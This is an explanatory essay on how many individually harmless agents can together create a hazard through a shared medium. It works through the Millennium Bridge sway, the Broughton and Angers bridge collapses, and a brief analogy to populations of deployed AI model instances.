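# Hazards that arise when many harmless agents act through a shared medium

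## How harmless actions add up to a hazard

On 10 June 2000, the Millennium Bridge, a new footbridge over the Thames in London, opened to the public and began to sway from side to side. People were only walking across, and any one of them could have crossed alone without moving the deck noticeably. Two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, report in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that the sway appeared when a large crowd was on the deck and died down when people left or stopped walking. The puzzle is how so many harmless footsteps combined to shake the bridge.

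The bridge is a well-known example of a wider class of hazards, in which many actors who are each harmless together cause harm. Such hazards also arise in traffic, financial markets and electricity grids, and some researchers expect them among AI systems. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a walker, a driver, a trading program or an AI system. A shared medium is whatever the agents all act on and respond to, such as a bridge deck, a lane of traffic or a market price. An agent is individually benign if it intends no harm and does none when it acts alone in an undisturbed medium. The medium must be undisturbed because a person walks differently on a moving deck than on a still one.

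### Pushes that cancel and pushes that add

A walker pushes the ground sideways with every step, in opposite directions with the left and right foot. The push is weak, about a tenth of the vertical force in normal walking, according to *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021). This example assumes 1,000 people on a deck, each pushing with a force of 25 newtons, roughly the weight of two and a half litres of water.

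If the walkers all keep their own time, most of the pushes cancel. Two walkers are enough to see how. At a given moment they push either the same way, which makes 50 newtons, or opposite ways, which makes nothing. To get a typical size, average the squares of the two outcomes (2,500 and 0, so 1,250) and take the square root: about 35 newtons, not 50. Each further walker adds another 625, the square of 25, to that average. A thousand walkers bring it to 625,000, and the root of that is about 790 newtons. So the total grows with the square root of the number, and a crowd four times as large pushes only twice as hard. (This works because the pushes go both ways at random. Harms that only go one way, like litter, just add up.)

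If the same 1,000 people all push in the same direction at the same moments, none of their pushes cancel. The total force is 25,000 newtons, about 32 times as much as when the pushes partly cancel. When agents act at the same moments, or "in step", their combined effect grows in proportion to their number. They may act in step on command, to music or because the medium sets the timing.

Before 2000, bridge designers mostly relied on walkers' sideways forces cancelling out. Belykh and colleagues explain that engineers paid little attention to sideways vibration because the force was small and they assumed that a crowd without a common rhythm would produce a negligible response. Boniface, Bui and colleagues turned the square-root rule into a method of calculation in a French guide for footbridge designers, *Guide pour l'évaluation du comportement vibratoire des passerelles piétonnes* (2006).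 They simulated each kind of random crowd 500 times, worked out how many walkers in perfect step would shake the bridge as hard, and took the value that 95 percent of the runs stayed below. For a very dense crowd, it was 1.85 times the square root of the number of people. By that cautious rule, 1,000 walkers count as 59 in perfect step. At 25 newtons each, that is about 1,460 newtons, or under 6 percent of the force all 1,000 could exert in step.

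The guide also reports a case where the rule failed, which shows that adding up steps as if people took them on solid ground leaves something out. Fujino and colleagues measured the sideways sway of a large footbridge under a very dense crowd and found that the square-root rule underestimated it by a factor of up to ten. To get the right order of magnitude, they had to count a fifth of the crowd as if it were in step, which for 1,000 people means 200 walkers instead of about 32.

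### Responses to the medium's own motion

It leaves out the effect of the deck on the people. When the deck moves, walkers adjust their steps to keep their balance, and the adjusted steps act on the deck. This is feedback, a loop in which agents respond to a change in the medium and their response enlarges or reduces that change.

Arup's engineers measured the loop in crowd tests on the bridge. They found that the average sideways push per walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck. Ingenia gives the relation as F = K × V, where F is the push, V the speed of the deck and K a constant. Two other Arup engineers, Low and Burnton, propose a K of 300 newtons for each metre per second in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*. With that value, each walker pushes with about 3 newtons when the deck moves at 1 centimetre per second, and 30 newtons when it moves at 10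 centimetres per second.

| Total sideways push, in newtons | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own timing, 25 newtons each | 79 | 250 | 790 |
| In step, 25 newtons each | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Response to a deck moving at 1 cm per second | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Response to a deck moving at 10 cm per second | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The last two rows describe the same crowd. For independent walkers, or for walkers in step, the number of people alone determines the push. The push from people responding to the deck's movement also depends on how fast the deck is already moving, and it makes the deck move faster. For 10 people on a slowly moving deck, this response is 30 newtons, less than the 79 newtons from their ordinary random steps, so a trial with ten walkers could easily miss it.

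The walkers' responses to the deck's movement need not cancel, even though the walkers aren't coordinating. Belykh and colleagues show why, using two walkers who are mirror images of each other. On a still deck, one pushes left exactly as hard as the other pushes right. If the deck slides left while their feet are down, the leg pushing left leans further from the vertical and pushes sideways harder, while the leg pushing right comes closer to upright and pushes less. The net push is to the left, the direction the deck was already moving. Random timing cancels the part of each step that is unrelated to the deck's movement, but that movement biases every walker's step at once, and on average the bias remains.

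Walkers don't have to be in step to make a bridge sway. Boniface and colleagues, like Arup before them, explained the sway by people falling into the rhythm of the deck. Some people on a strongly swaying deck may well do so, but Czaplewski and Bocian (2025) write in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading* that this is neither the dominant mechanism nor a necessary one. Belykh and colleagues simulated three models of walking. In one, the walkers keep a fixed pace and cannot fall into step, but the simulated bridge still became unstable. In the other two, the sway grew first and any common rhythm came later.

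A crowd's response to its medium is dangerous only if it amplifies the disturbance, and it can instead reduce it. At some ratios between the walking rate and the bridge's own rate of sway, the simulated walkers took energy out of the motion and steadied the deck. On average over the range that Belykh and colleagues considered, however, the destabilizing effect was much larger.

### Where the threshold comes from

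A swaying deck with nobody on it comes to rest, because the structure gradually absorbs the energy of the motion. Damping is this capacity of a medium to absorb a disturbance so that it dies away. Walkers whose response on average feeds energy into the sway work against the damping, and engineers therefore call their effect negative damping. In the formula that Belykh and colleagues derive, the damping that remains is the deck's own damping minus the number of walkers times the negative damping of the average walker. It reaches zero when

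critical number = damping of the deck ÷ negative damping per walker.

The critical number of agents is the number whose combined effect equals what the medium can absorb. Above that number, small disturbances grow.

Suppose a deck resists sway with 30,000 newtons for each metre per second of movement, and each walker pushes along with the sway with 300 newtons for each metre per second. The critical number of walkers is then 100. If only 50 people are on the deck when a gust of wind starts a slight sway, their response replaces half the energy that damping removes. Engineers describe such a loop by its gain, the size of a response divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it, which here is one half. A disturbance of 1 causes a response of a half, which causes a quarter, then an eighth, and the series adds up to 2. The walkers have doubled the effect of any steady push in time with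 the sway. With 90 people the gain is 0.9 and the series adds up to 10; with 99 people it adds up to 100. With 100 people the gain is 1, so each response is as large as the disturbance before it and the series has no finite sum.

A response to a shared medium has no fixed size. When more than a critical number of people walk on a bridge, for example, its sway keeps growing until something else stops it. On the Millennium Bridge, the sway stopped growing because people had difficulty walking, and many held on to the balustrades. The critical number there was about 165 people, according to *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016).

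Low and Burnton say that no particular amount of sway makes a deck unstable. The energy that a walker feeds in each second is force times speed, and the force is itself proportional to the speed, so the energy rises with the square of the speed. The energy that the damping absorbs rises in the same way. Doubling the sway therefore quadruples both and leaves the balance between them unchanged. A crowd above the critical number is unstable even on a deck that is barely moving, while a smaller crowd is stable even on a deck that has had a hard knock, as long as these proportions hold.

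People on the bridge therefore get very little warning. According to Ingenia, the movements stay low and show no evidence of the effect until the crowd reaches the critical number. The round figures above suggest why. A sway too small to feel may still be too small to feel when it doubles, and the tenfold increase comes only with the last tenth of the crowd. The Arup engineers concluded that a bridge's good record under smaller crowds does not show how it will behave at the critical number. Even past that number, the deck may stay steady for a while. Low and Burnton report that in the tests on the bridge, the instability did not always start as soon as the crowd grew too large. It seemed to need a trigger, possibly the wind. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will always come.

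The critical number of walkers depends on both the crowd and the deck. Fitting enough dampers to double the deck's damping doubles the number, even if nobody walks any differently. Nobody could work out the number by studying one walker on firm ground, however thoroughly, because the study would include neither the walker's response to movement nor the deck's damping.

Belykh and colleagues think the mechanism applies well beyond bridges. They suggest that it may explain the faint tones that some ears emit, through the combined action of tiny uncoordinated hair cells, and the boom-and-bust cycles of economies. Their simulations are all of walkers, but they state more generally that separate agents with no leader and no common rhythm can set a whole system oscillating if each adds a little positive feedback.

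### Models, instances and populations

Deciding what counts as a single agent takes care with AI systems, because many copies of one model can run at once. An AI model is a trained program, produced by one long and expensive training process, and an instance is one running copy of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. The deployed population is all the AI agents in use at one time, whoever runs them, together with the people and systems they affect.

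A safety test usually examines one model. The tester gives an instance a question or task, often inside an isolated computer with imitation files and tools, then records and scores what it does. The tester repeats this from the same clean state, perhaps thousands of times with different tasks. In such a test, no other agents respond to the model and nothing that happens in one run affects the next, so even thousands of runs don't show what happens when many instances act at the same time.

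Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation" although they would soon interact with each other. They noted that most work on AI safety dealt with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. That focus is reasonable if the dangerous thresholds are in the models. Such a threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes able to do some particular harm, and a tester has a chance of finding out before release whether the model has reached it. A threshold in a population would be a critical number of instances. The same model, with the same test results, could be on the safe side of that threshold one month and the dangerous side the next, because more instances were running or because they had come to share a medium with less damping.

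Some of AI's threshold dangers may lie in single models and others in populations of them. Large numbers alone do not make a population dangerous, because if a million instances pushed a price up or down independently, their effects would mostly cancel out. For the danger to come from the population, the agents must respond to something they all move, their responses must on average add to the movement, and the medium must be unable to absorb the total.

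## The Millennium Bridge in London, 2000

The Millennium Bridge is a very shallow suspension bridge, 333 metres long in three spans. Its cables rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span. According to Ingenia, up to 100,000 people crossed it on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 on the deck at once. The south span often swayed at 0.77 hertz (cycles per second) and the centre span at 0.49 hertz. The north span, whose natural frequency is 1.05 hertz, swayed less often. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) puts the largest movements at about 70 millimetres on the centre span and 50 millimetres on the south span. The deck's up-and-down movement stayed within the range its designers predicted. The sideways movement kept coming back with the crowds, and the bridge closed on 12 June.

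People rarely take more than about two steps a second. The left and right feet push sideways in opposite directions, so the sideways push repeats every two steps, rarely more than about once a second. Designers expected these pushes to cancel out across a crowd and had little warning that they might not. Ingenia reports that engineers had not widely published earlier cases of sideways sway, and that no published description gave the size of the force, so nobody could calculate how to design against it. In 2016, according to *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge*, the US guide for footbridges still had no method for modelling the load from a crowd whose steps come into phase.

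### Walkers as negative dampers

After the closure, Arup's engineers had people walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, but they thought only a crowd on the bridge itself would reproduce the conditions of the opening day. They ran the first such test in July 2000 with 100 people. Newland, an engineer who advised the bridge's main funding body, explains in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* how they worked out the force. They had a fixed number of people walk steadily over one span, at the pace that matched its sway, and recorded the deck's acceleration. They already knew how much energy the damping absorbed at a given speed. The energy the crowd supplied had to go either into the damping or into a larger sway, so the engineers could calculate how hard the crowd was pushing and divide by the number of people to get the average push per walker.

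When the engineers plotted these averages against the sideways speed of the deck, the points lay roughly along a straight line, F = K × V, with slope K. Newland thinks the line is straight because, as the sway grows, each person pushes a little harder and more people move in time with the deck. The measurement therefore fits more than one explanation of what the walkers were doing.

A damper, such as the shock absorber in a car, resists movement with a force proportional to speed. A walker's average push is also proportional to the bridge's speed, but it acts in the direction of the movement, so Arup's engineers called pedestrians negative dampers.

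To find the critical number, treat one span as a single mass on a spring. Newton's second law gives

M × A + c₀ × V + S × X = N × K × V

Here M is the mass, A its acceleration, V its speed and X its distance from the rest position. S is the stiffness of the spring, c₀ the damping of the empty deck and N the number of walkers. The damping force and the crowd's push both depend on V, so they combine into one term:

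M × A + (c₀ − N × K) × V + S × X = 0

This equation describes an empty deck with damping c₀ − N × K instead of c₀. It is the formula of Belykh and colleagues, with K as the average walker's negative damping. The critical number of walkers is therefore c₀ ÷ K.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that c₀ is 50,000 newtons for each metre per second (N·s/m). With K at 300, the critical number is about 167 people. The table shows what happens to a slight sway above and below that number, for a deck with a mass of 113,000 kilograms.

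| Walkers | Damping left, in N·s/m | A slight sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | halves in 3 seconds |
| 100 | 20,000 | halves in 8 seconds |
| 160 | 2,000 | halves in 78 seconds |
| 170 | −1,000 | doubles in 157 seconds |
| 200 | −10,000 | doubles in 16 seconds |

With 160 people on the bridge, only 4 percent of the damping is left. A sway still dies away, but it grows if there are 170 people. It grows slowly just past the critical number, so someone adding people may go some way beyond that number before noticing anything.

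### The test with a growing crowd

Arup's engineers also tested for the critical number of walkers directly, on the north span, before fitting any dampers. People walked back and forth across the span while the engineers raised the number in steps. Newland reports that the deck's acceleration increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, then rose so violently that the engineers stopped the test. The north span has room for perhaps 700 people, so the sharp rise began at less than a quarter of its capacity. If the 2,000 people on the bridge at the busiest moments of the opening day had spread out evenly, about 490 would have been on the north span.

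The engineers had told the walkers to keep to the pace that matched the deck's sway, which ordinary pedestrians have no reason to do. A crowd test at Singapore's Changi Airport suggests that sway can build up without this instruction. *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* (2004) describes how the organisers sent volunteers onto a 140-metre footbridge and told them to walk casually. The sideways vibration steadily increased while all 150 of them circulated for several minutes.

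The damping of 50,000 in the example above is not a measurement, and the measured values fit the London test less well. Arup's formula comes from Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, and Low and Burnton restate it as

critical number = 4π × c × f × M ÷ (µ × K)

The top line is c₀ in another form, where c is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop the deck from swinging at all, f is the deck's rate of sway and M is the moving mass. The factor µ allows for where people stand, because the deck moves less near the ends of a span. A walker at a point that moves half as far as the middle pushes half as hard, and that push is half as effective at driving the sway, so the walker counts for a quarter as much as one at the middle. For people spread evenly along a span that bends in a smooth arc, µ is one half.

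According to Strogatz and colleagues, the north span before the repair had a damping of 0.75 percent, a frequency of 1.03 hertz and a mass of 113,000 kilograms, which make c₀ about 11,000 N·s/m. With K at 300 and µ at one half, the critical number is 73 people, less than half of the 166 in the test. Without the allowance for position, it would be 37.

Several things could contribute to the gap. Low and Burnton proposed a K of 300 as a provisional value for all low frequencies and called for more tests. The formula would give the right answer for the north span with a K of about 130. The damping is also uncertain. Belykh and colleagues simulated a deck of the same mass with a damping of 29,251 N·s/m, and the formula gives 195 people with that figure. The test probably overshot too, because the engineers added people faster than the sway could respond. Strogatz and colleagues corrected for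 this in their own model, but their estimate of the walkers' sensitivity changed by only about a tenth, so overshooting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The formula accounts for the sudden onset, but an engineer who used it to estimate how many people could safely use the north span could have been wrong by a factor of two, even with measurements of that span.

### How two walkers out of step can push together

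The body sizes that Belykh and colleagues used in their simulations make it possible to put numbers on their two mirror-image walkers.

A walker balances on one leg at a time, and the standing leg acts like a stiff strut between the foot and the body's centre of mass. If the foot is to the right of the centre of mass, the leg slopes outwards and pushes the deck to the right. The push is roughly proportional to the sideways distance between the foot and the centre of mass. For a person of 77 kilograms with a leg length of 1.17 metres, it is about 6.4 newtons per centimetre.

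Suppose one walker has just put down a right foot, 5 centimetres to the right of the body's centre, and another has just put down a left foot, 5 centimetres to the left. The first pushes the deck to the right with 32 newtons and the second pushes it to the left with 32 newtons, so the pushes cancel. Then the deck slides 1 centimetre to the left, carrying both feet with it while the walkers' heavy bodies lag behind. The first walker's foot is now 4 centimetres from the body's centre, and the push to the right falls to 26 newtons. The second walker's foot is now 6 centimetres from the centre, and the push to the left rises to 39 newtons. Together they push the deck with a net 13 newtons to the left, the direction it was already moving, although neither has changed the timing of a step.

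When the deck slides back to the right, the same thing happens in reverse. Because the walker gets a new foothold with every step, the imbalance depends on how far the deck moves during a step rather than on its position. A faster deck moves further in that time, which helps explain why the push grows with speed.

The example leaves out where people place their next step. Walkers place each foot to catch their body's sideways fall, but it is uncertain whether they judge that fall against the moving deck or the still surroundings. Belykh and colleagues simulated both on a deck swaying at 0.4 hertz, and found that walkers added energy to the sway if they used the surroundings and removed energy if they used the deck. The limited laboratory evidence suggests that people use the surroundings, though a real crowd could contain both kinds of walker. The direction of the average effect therefore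 depends on how people balance, which nobody could have learned from the bridge's drawings.

Belykh and colleagues also simulated the crowd test, adding up to 275 walkers one at a time, 10 or 20 seconds apart. In all three of their models of walking, the large sway began when the calculated total damping fell below zero. The deck did not have to sway at the walkers' rate. The critical number of walkers was lowest when the deck's rate was about 1.3 times the walkers' rate in two of the models, and about 1.1 times in the third.

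### Did the crowd fall into step?

On the account that Arup's engineers gave in Ingenia, a chance agreement between steps starts a slight sway, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with it, and their pushes then line up with the deck's movement and enlarge it. Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each of their walkers has a natural pace and pushes with a force that never exceeds 30 newtons. When the deck sways, the walkers shift the timing of their steps, and the more it sways the faster they shift. In this model too there is a critical number:

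critical number = 4 × c × S ÷ (π × G × C × P)

As before, c is the damping fraction and S is the stiffness. G is a walker's maximum push, C is how readily walkers shift their timing, and P is larger when more of them have a natural pace close to the deck's rate of sway. Below the critical number, the walkers stay out of step and the deck stays still. Above it, those whose pace is close enough fall into step with the deck, and the rest keep their own pace.

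The two accounts differ on how people who stay out of step affect the deck. In Strogatz and colleagues' model, these people do no net work on the deck, because its movement can change the timing of their pushes but not the force. In Belykh and colleagues' account, the movement also changes the force, as in the example of the 26 and 39 newtons, so a crowd can drive the deck without any change in timing.

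The model of walkers falling into step matches the critical number on the north span only because Strogatz and colleagues chose C to make it match, and they described their equation for the walkers as tentative. The model also gives a typical sway of about 20 millimetres, close to what the engineers recorded, though they had stopped the test while the sway was still growing. However, *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* points out that models of this type have no threshold when everyone has the same natural pace, so even a very small crowd would set the deck moving.

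A video of the opening day shows dozens of pedestrians rocking from side to side in time with the deck. Many people regard it as the best evidence that the crowd fell into step, but Belykh and colleagues reply that it shows heads and upper bodies rather than feet. Anyone standing or walking on a swaying deck will rock with it, and the people in the video move forward at visibly different speeds. The forces on the bridge are better evidence. The sideways forces varied with the deck's movement, but the vertical forces were random. If most of the crowd had been stepping at the same moments, the vertical forces should have had a regular pattern too.

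The sway on the centre span is also hard to explain by matching steps. To match its 0.49 hertz sway, people would have to take about one step a second, roughly half the usual rate. Low and Burnton report that at 0.48 hertz, the slowest sway in Arup's tests, people instead weaved from side to side with the deck and could step at a faster rate. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, sensors recorded two sideways movements at once as crowds returned from a balloon festival, and neither matched the average walking rate.

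Direct counts of people in step are rare. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, which carried up to 2,000 people at a time, researchers estimated from video that at most 20 percent of the crowd were in step. By the square-root rule, 400 people walking in step would push about nine times as hard as 2,000 people with random timing. The estimate is evidence against a whole crowd walking to the deck's rhythm, but the people in step could still have enlarged the sway. The estimate doesn't show whether they started it, because the deck was already moving.

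Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson questioned the popular explanation, writing that the problem "has little to do with crowds walking in step". He compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat and making it rock more as they try to keep their balance. In 2008, the University of Bristol's *Why did the London Millennium Bridge 'wobble'?* reported that researchers had been surprised to find that people walking at random and balancing as normal could cause a large sway. In 2016, *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* still held that walkers had to lock on to the deck for the sway to become large, although perhaps not for it to start. Some of the scientists behind that paper then took part in the 2021 simulations in which the sway came first. Those simulations used one of the same models but added the walkers gradually, as in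 the real test.

The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, an announcement of the 2021 results, calls the older explanation a "synchronisation myth". That goes a little too far, since the lack of evidence for synchronisation on most of the bridges may only mean that nobody filmed people's feet. Falling into step can still affect how large a sway becomes. But the explanation that sway starts because of how people keep their balance fits more of the observations, and it works whether or not anyone falls into step. Arup fitted 37 viscous dampers and more than 50 tuned masses, and when 2,000 people walked over the bridge in January 2002, the sway stayed far below the agreed limit. This result could not show which explanation was right, because both formulas make the critical number of walkers proportional to the damping.

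The hazard on the Millennium Bridge required coupling, meaning that each walker both felt the deck move and pushed on it, but it did not require the walkers to coordinate. Belykh and colleagues note that on still ground, seeing and hearing other walkers does little to make a group fall into step. Even in the model of Strogatz and colleagues, walkers affect each other only through the deck. Telling a crowd to walk out of step would therefore be poor protection on a bridge like this one.

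### The record of other bridges

Dallard and colleagues concluded that the Millennium Bridge's technical innovations had nothing to do with the sway, though its unusual look made the design easy to blame. They expected any bridge with a natural sideways frequency below about 1.3 hertz to sway in the same way under a large enough crowd. Belykh and colleagues have since collected reports of about 30 bridges that swayed sideways under crowds, including arches, girder bridges and suspension bridges. One is a German footbridge, reported in 1972, that responded strongly to 300 to 400 people. Others are large road bridges, such as the Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand, a conventional box-girder bridge that swayed under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. During the blackout of 2003, people who packed the Brooklyn Bridge in New York felt seasick and could not keep their balance if they stood still.

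On one of these bridges, the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, roughly doubling the number of people increased the maximum sideways acceleration sixfold, from 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people to 1.2 with 145.

Most of these episodes caused alarm rather than injury, but a swaying bridge can lead to deaths even if it doesn't break. In Cambodia in 2010, the swaying of a bridge with more than 7,000 people on it set off a panic, and 456 people died in the stampede. In the earliest case in Belykh and colleagues' tables, a bridge at Angers, France, collapsed in 1850 while a battalion of soldiers was marching across it.

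## Soldiers on suspension bridges: Broughton, 1831, and Angers, 1850

The belief that people shake bridges by walking in step is much older than the Millennium Bridge. It owes much to the collapse of two bridges under soldiers, at Broughton near Manchester in 1831 and at Angers in western France in 1850. In both cases weak metal gave way while the deck was moving, but some later accounts leave out the weak metal.

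### The bolt at Broughton

The Broughton bridge, opened in 1826, was 144 feet (44 metres) long and hung from iron chains over the River Irwell. *Broughton Suspension Bridge*, an entry in Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, reprints the Lancaster Gazette's report of 23 April 1831. A party of the 60th Rifles, about 70 officers and men, was returning to barracks from an exercise. The leading men had just reached the far bank when the party heard a noise like an irregular volley of musketry. One end of the bridge then came away, with a large part of the stone pier, and fell into the river. About 40 men landed in the water or caught in the railings. Six went to hospital with fractures and 14 others had lesser injuries, but the river was low and nobody died.

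The Gazette's report does not mention marching in step, but the Manchester Guardian had covered this a week earlier, on 16 April. It reported that 74 men, marching four abreast, felt the bridge begin to vibrate in time with their footsteps. This amused them. Some whistled a marching tune, and they started to "humour it by the manner in which they stepped", which made the bridge vibrate more.

The Gazette dates the accident to Monday 11 April, but most other accounts give 12 April. The Musée du Génie's *Angers*, a military engineering museum's history of the French disaster, wrongly reports that 40 soldiers died at Broughton, perhaps because roughly that number fell.

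The chains ran over the towers and down to anchorages in the ground, where bolts two inches thick joined the last links to iron straps. One of these bolts broke. Manchester Victorian Architects' *Suspension Bridge, Broughton* reprints a description of the failure from a treatise on suspension bridges that Charles Stewart Drewry, a civil engineer, wrote a year later. The bolt was reportedly made of bad iron, with a grainy, crystalline fracture like that of cast iron. Another engineer, Eaton Hodgkinson, visited the site immediately after the accident. According to Grace's Guide, he found that a main chain had failed near its underground end, where an apparent error in construction had made it weaker.

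Hodgkinson had questioned the strength of these stay chains three years earlier and called for rigorous tests, which nobody carried out. The inquiry criticised the anchorage for relying on one bolt instead of two. Several other bolts had bent without breaking. According to a 1975 account in the Manchester Evening News, the inquiry concluded that the vibration from the marching had brought on the failure, but that the bolt would have failed eventually anyway.

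### Pushing a deck at its own rate

When someone pushes down on a bridge deck and releases it, the deck bounces at a particular rate, called its natural frequency. If more pushes come at that rate, each one arrives when the deck is already moving the same way and adds energy to the bounce. This effect, called resonance, makes the bounce grow until damping absorbs as much energy in each cycle as the pushes supply.

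To see how large the bounce gets, compare it with the still deflection, the distance the deck would sag if the same force simply rested on it. For regular pushes on a single mass on a spring,

bounce ÷ still deflection = 1 ÷ √[(1 − r²)² + (2 × c × r)²]

r is the rate of the pushes divided by the natural frequency, and c is the damping fraction, as in the formulas for the Millennium Bridge. When the pushes come at the natural frequency, r is 1, the first bracket is zero and the ratio becomes 1 ÷ (2 × c). With 1 percent damping, this is 1 ÷ 0.02, so the deck moves 50 times as far as it would under the same force applied steadily.

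| Rate of pushes ÷ natural frequency | Bounce ÷ still deflection, 1% damping | Bounce ÷ still deflection, 5% damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.98 | 23 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The peak is narrow on a lightly damped deck. With 1 percent damping, a pace 2 percent too slow loses more than half of the effect, and one 10 percent too slow loses nearly nine tenths. Extra damping greatly reduces the movement at the peak but has little effect away from it. A bounce at the matching rate builds up quickly. After ten pushes, or about five seconds at two steps a second, the deck is moving 23 times as far as the same force would move it if applied steadily.

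The resonance caused by soldiers marching in step has no critical number of men at which it begins. Doubling the number in step doubles the bounce, and the bridge's damping limits how large it grows. Walkers who act as negative dampers, by contrast, reduce the damping itself.

### How much of the load came from marching

Drewry estimated how much load the marching added at Broughton. The bridge weighed about 43 tons, and the 60 men said to be on the deck weighed 4.8 tons. (These are imperial tons, each slightly over 1,000 kilograms.) Because the chains met the anchorage at a shallow angle, the load on it was 1.55 times the total weight. Two bolts shared this load, so each would have held about 37 tons with everyone standing still. A sound bolt of the same size would have broken at 68.75 tons, so Drewry inferred that the stepping must have added about 30 tons to the load on the bolt.

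The men's weight alone accounts for less than 4 of the 37 tons. For their stepping to add another 30 tons, the deck had to magnify its effect many times, which resonance could have done. Suppose the force from men in step rises and falls by 40 percent of their weight. On a rigid deck, this would change the load on each bolt by about 1.5 tons. The deck would have to magnify that change about 21 times, as it would if the steps matched its natural frequency and its damping were 2.4 percent. This is only a rough check, because men near the ends of a deck push it less effectively than men in the middle.

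But the 30 tons is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because Drewry's calculation assumes a sound bolt and the real one apparently wasn't. If the poor iron had made it 30 percent weaker, the stepping would have needed to add only 11 tons. The bolts were also much too small. Drewry thought it imprudent to put more than 18 tons on one, yet the weight of the empty bridge put a constant 33 tons on each. Drewry recommended bolts about 3.5 inches thick, which would have been about five times as strong, because a bolt's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness.

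So a proper bolt would almost certainly have survived the marching, and the original bolt would probably have failed even without it. Belykh and colleagues attribute the collapse to a "dynamical instability induced by marching troops" and do not mention the bolt.

### The storm at Angers

The Basse-Chaîne bridge at Angers hung from wire cables and spanned 102 metres over the River Maine. On 16 April 1850, two battalions of a light infantry regiment crossed it safely. The third arrived late in the morning, in a storm that had already set the deck swinging. According to the official commission of inquiry, 483 soldiers and four other people were on the bridge when a cable on the right bank broke three to four metres underground. The cable next to it broke about a second later. That end of the deck dropped and threw the men into the river.

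More than 200 people died. The commission counted 226. The Musée du Génie gives 222 soldiers and two toll collectors, and notes that other sources put the soldiers at 226. In memoirs published in 1896, Charles Duban, a corporal in the battalion, remembered seven officers and about 380 men.

The accounts also conflict on whether the men were in step. The Musée du Génie's summary of the commission's findings includes resonance from troops marching in cadence, but also a report that an officer had ordered them to break step at the entrance to the bridge. In the storm and on a moving deck, the soldiers may not have taken in the order. According to Structurae, a database of structures, the troops walked out of step, as the lieutenant colonel had ordered. Duban, however, wrote in the memoirs that the lieutenant colonel committed the "unforgivable imprudence" of letting the men cross without spacing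 them out and, above all, without breaking step.

The commission's account is probably more reliable, since it investigated the same year. Duban had gone ahead into the town to fetch bread and prepare lodgings, so he may never have heard the order. His memoirs came out 46 years later and give a death toll that is far too high. Even so, Duban's version of the marching resembles the one that reached a wide public. Chest of Books' *History Of Bridge Building Part 3*, which reproduces an old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, gives Angers as its example of a bridge that broke because men marched in step. The article also puts 487 soldiers on the bridge, apparently by counting the four others as soldiers.

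### Timing from a command and timing from the deck

Even men who obeyed the order to break step may have ended up in step. Survivors described reeling from side to side like drunks, hardly able to stay on their feet. Belykh and colleagues quote an account in which the movement of the bridge "involuntarily gave the soldier a certain cadence".

If so, the men took their timing from the deck and not from a command, which makes resonance much more likely. A pace set by an officer causes a large bounce only if it happens to fall very close to the deck's natural frequency. Men who fit their steps to the deck's movement match its frequency without trying, and keep matching it. The riflemen at Broughton seem to have come onto the bridge at a common marching pace, which was close enough to the deck's natural frequency for them to feel a response, and then followed the deck's movement for fun.

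The commission also named a cause that doesn't require soldiers to march in step. As the deck swung, the soldiers moved from side to side to keep their balance, which made it swing more. Josephson's comparison with people standing up in a small boat would fit Angers at least as well as London.

### The rusted cables

The cables at Angers had rusted inside their anchorages. In a textbook quoted by the Musée du Génie, Jean Résal, who taught bridge design at the École des Ponts et Chaussées in Paris, describes how this happened to bridges of the period. Builders ran the end of each cable down a narrow sloping shaft into the masonry. They often filled the top of the shaft with quicklime to prevent rust, but this generally failed. Nobody could inspect the buried part, and it rusted, especially where a river flooded the foundations. Eventually the cable broke and the bridge fell. After several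 accidents, engineers changed the design so that they could inspect the whole cable at any time.

A trial in 1851 did not clearly establish who was responsible. The engineers escaped blame because the bridge met its specification and had passed its acceptance tests. Those tests were more than ten years old and could not have revealed rust that formed later.

The cables held when the first two battalions crossed, though they were presumably just as rusty then. This is the best evidence of how much the rust explains. The third battalion was not tightly packed either, since 487 people on the span would have had about 1.5 square metres each. So the men's weight probably would not have broken the cables without the swinging. This inference is uncertain, because the earlier crossings could have broken some of the remaining wires, and nobody measured how much of the swinging came from the wind and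 how much from the men. But marching is harder to blame at Angers than at Broughton, because the storm had started the movement and the men had probably been ordered not to march in step.

### The order to break step

Modern accounts trace the rule that troops break step on bridges to the Broughton collapse. Grace's Guide and Manchester Victorian Architects both report that the British Army issued an order afterwards, though Manchester Victorian Architects limits it to weak bridges. Neither gives the order's date or wording. In France, the practice seems to have come before any clear regulation. Soldiers crossing the Basse-Chaîne bridge were usually ordered to break step and spread out, although Duban maintained that no regulation required this in 1850. Later drill regulations more explicitly required troops to break step before they reached a bridge. Notices on many bridges, including a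 railway suspension bridge at Niagara Falls, gave troops the same instruction.

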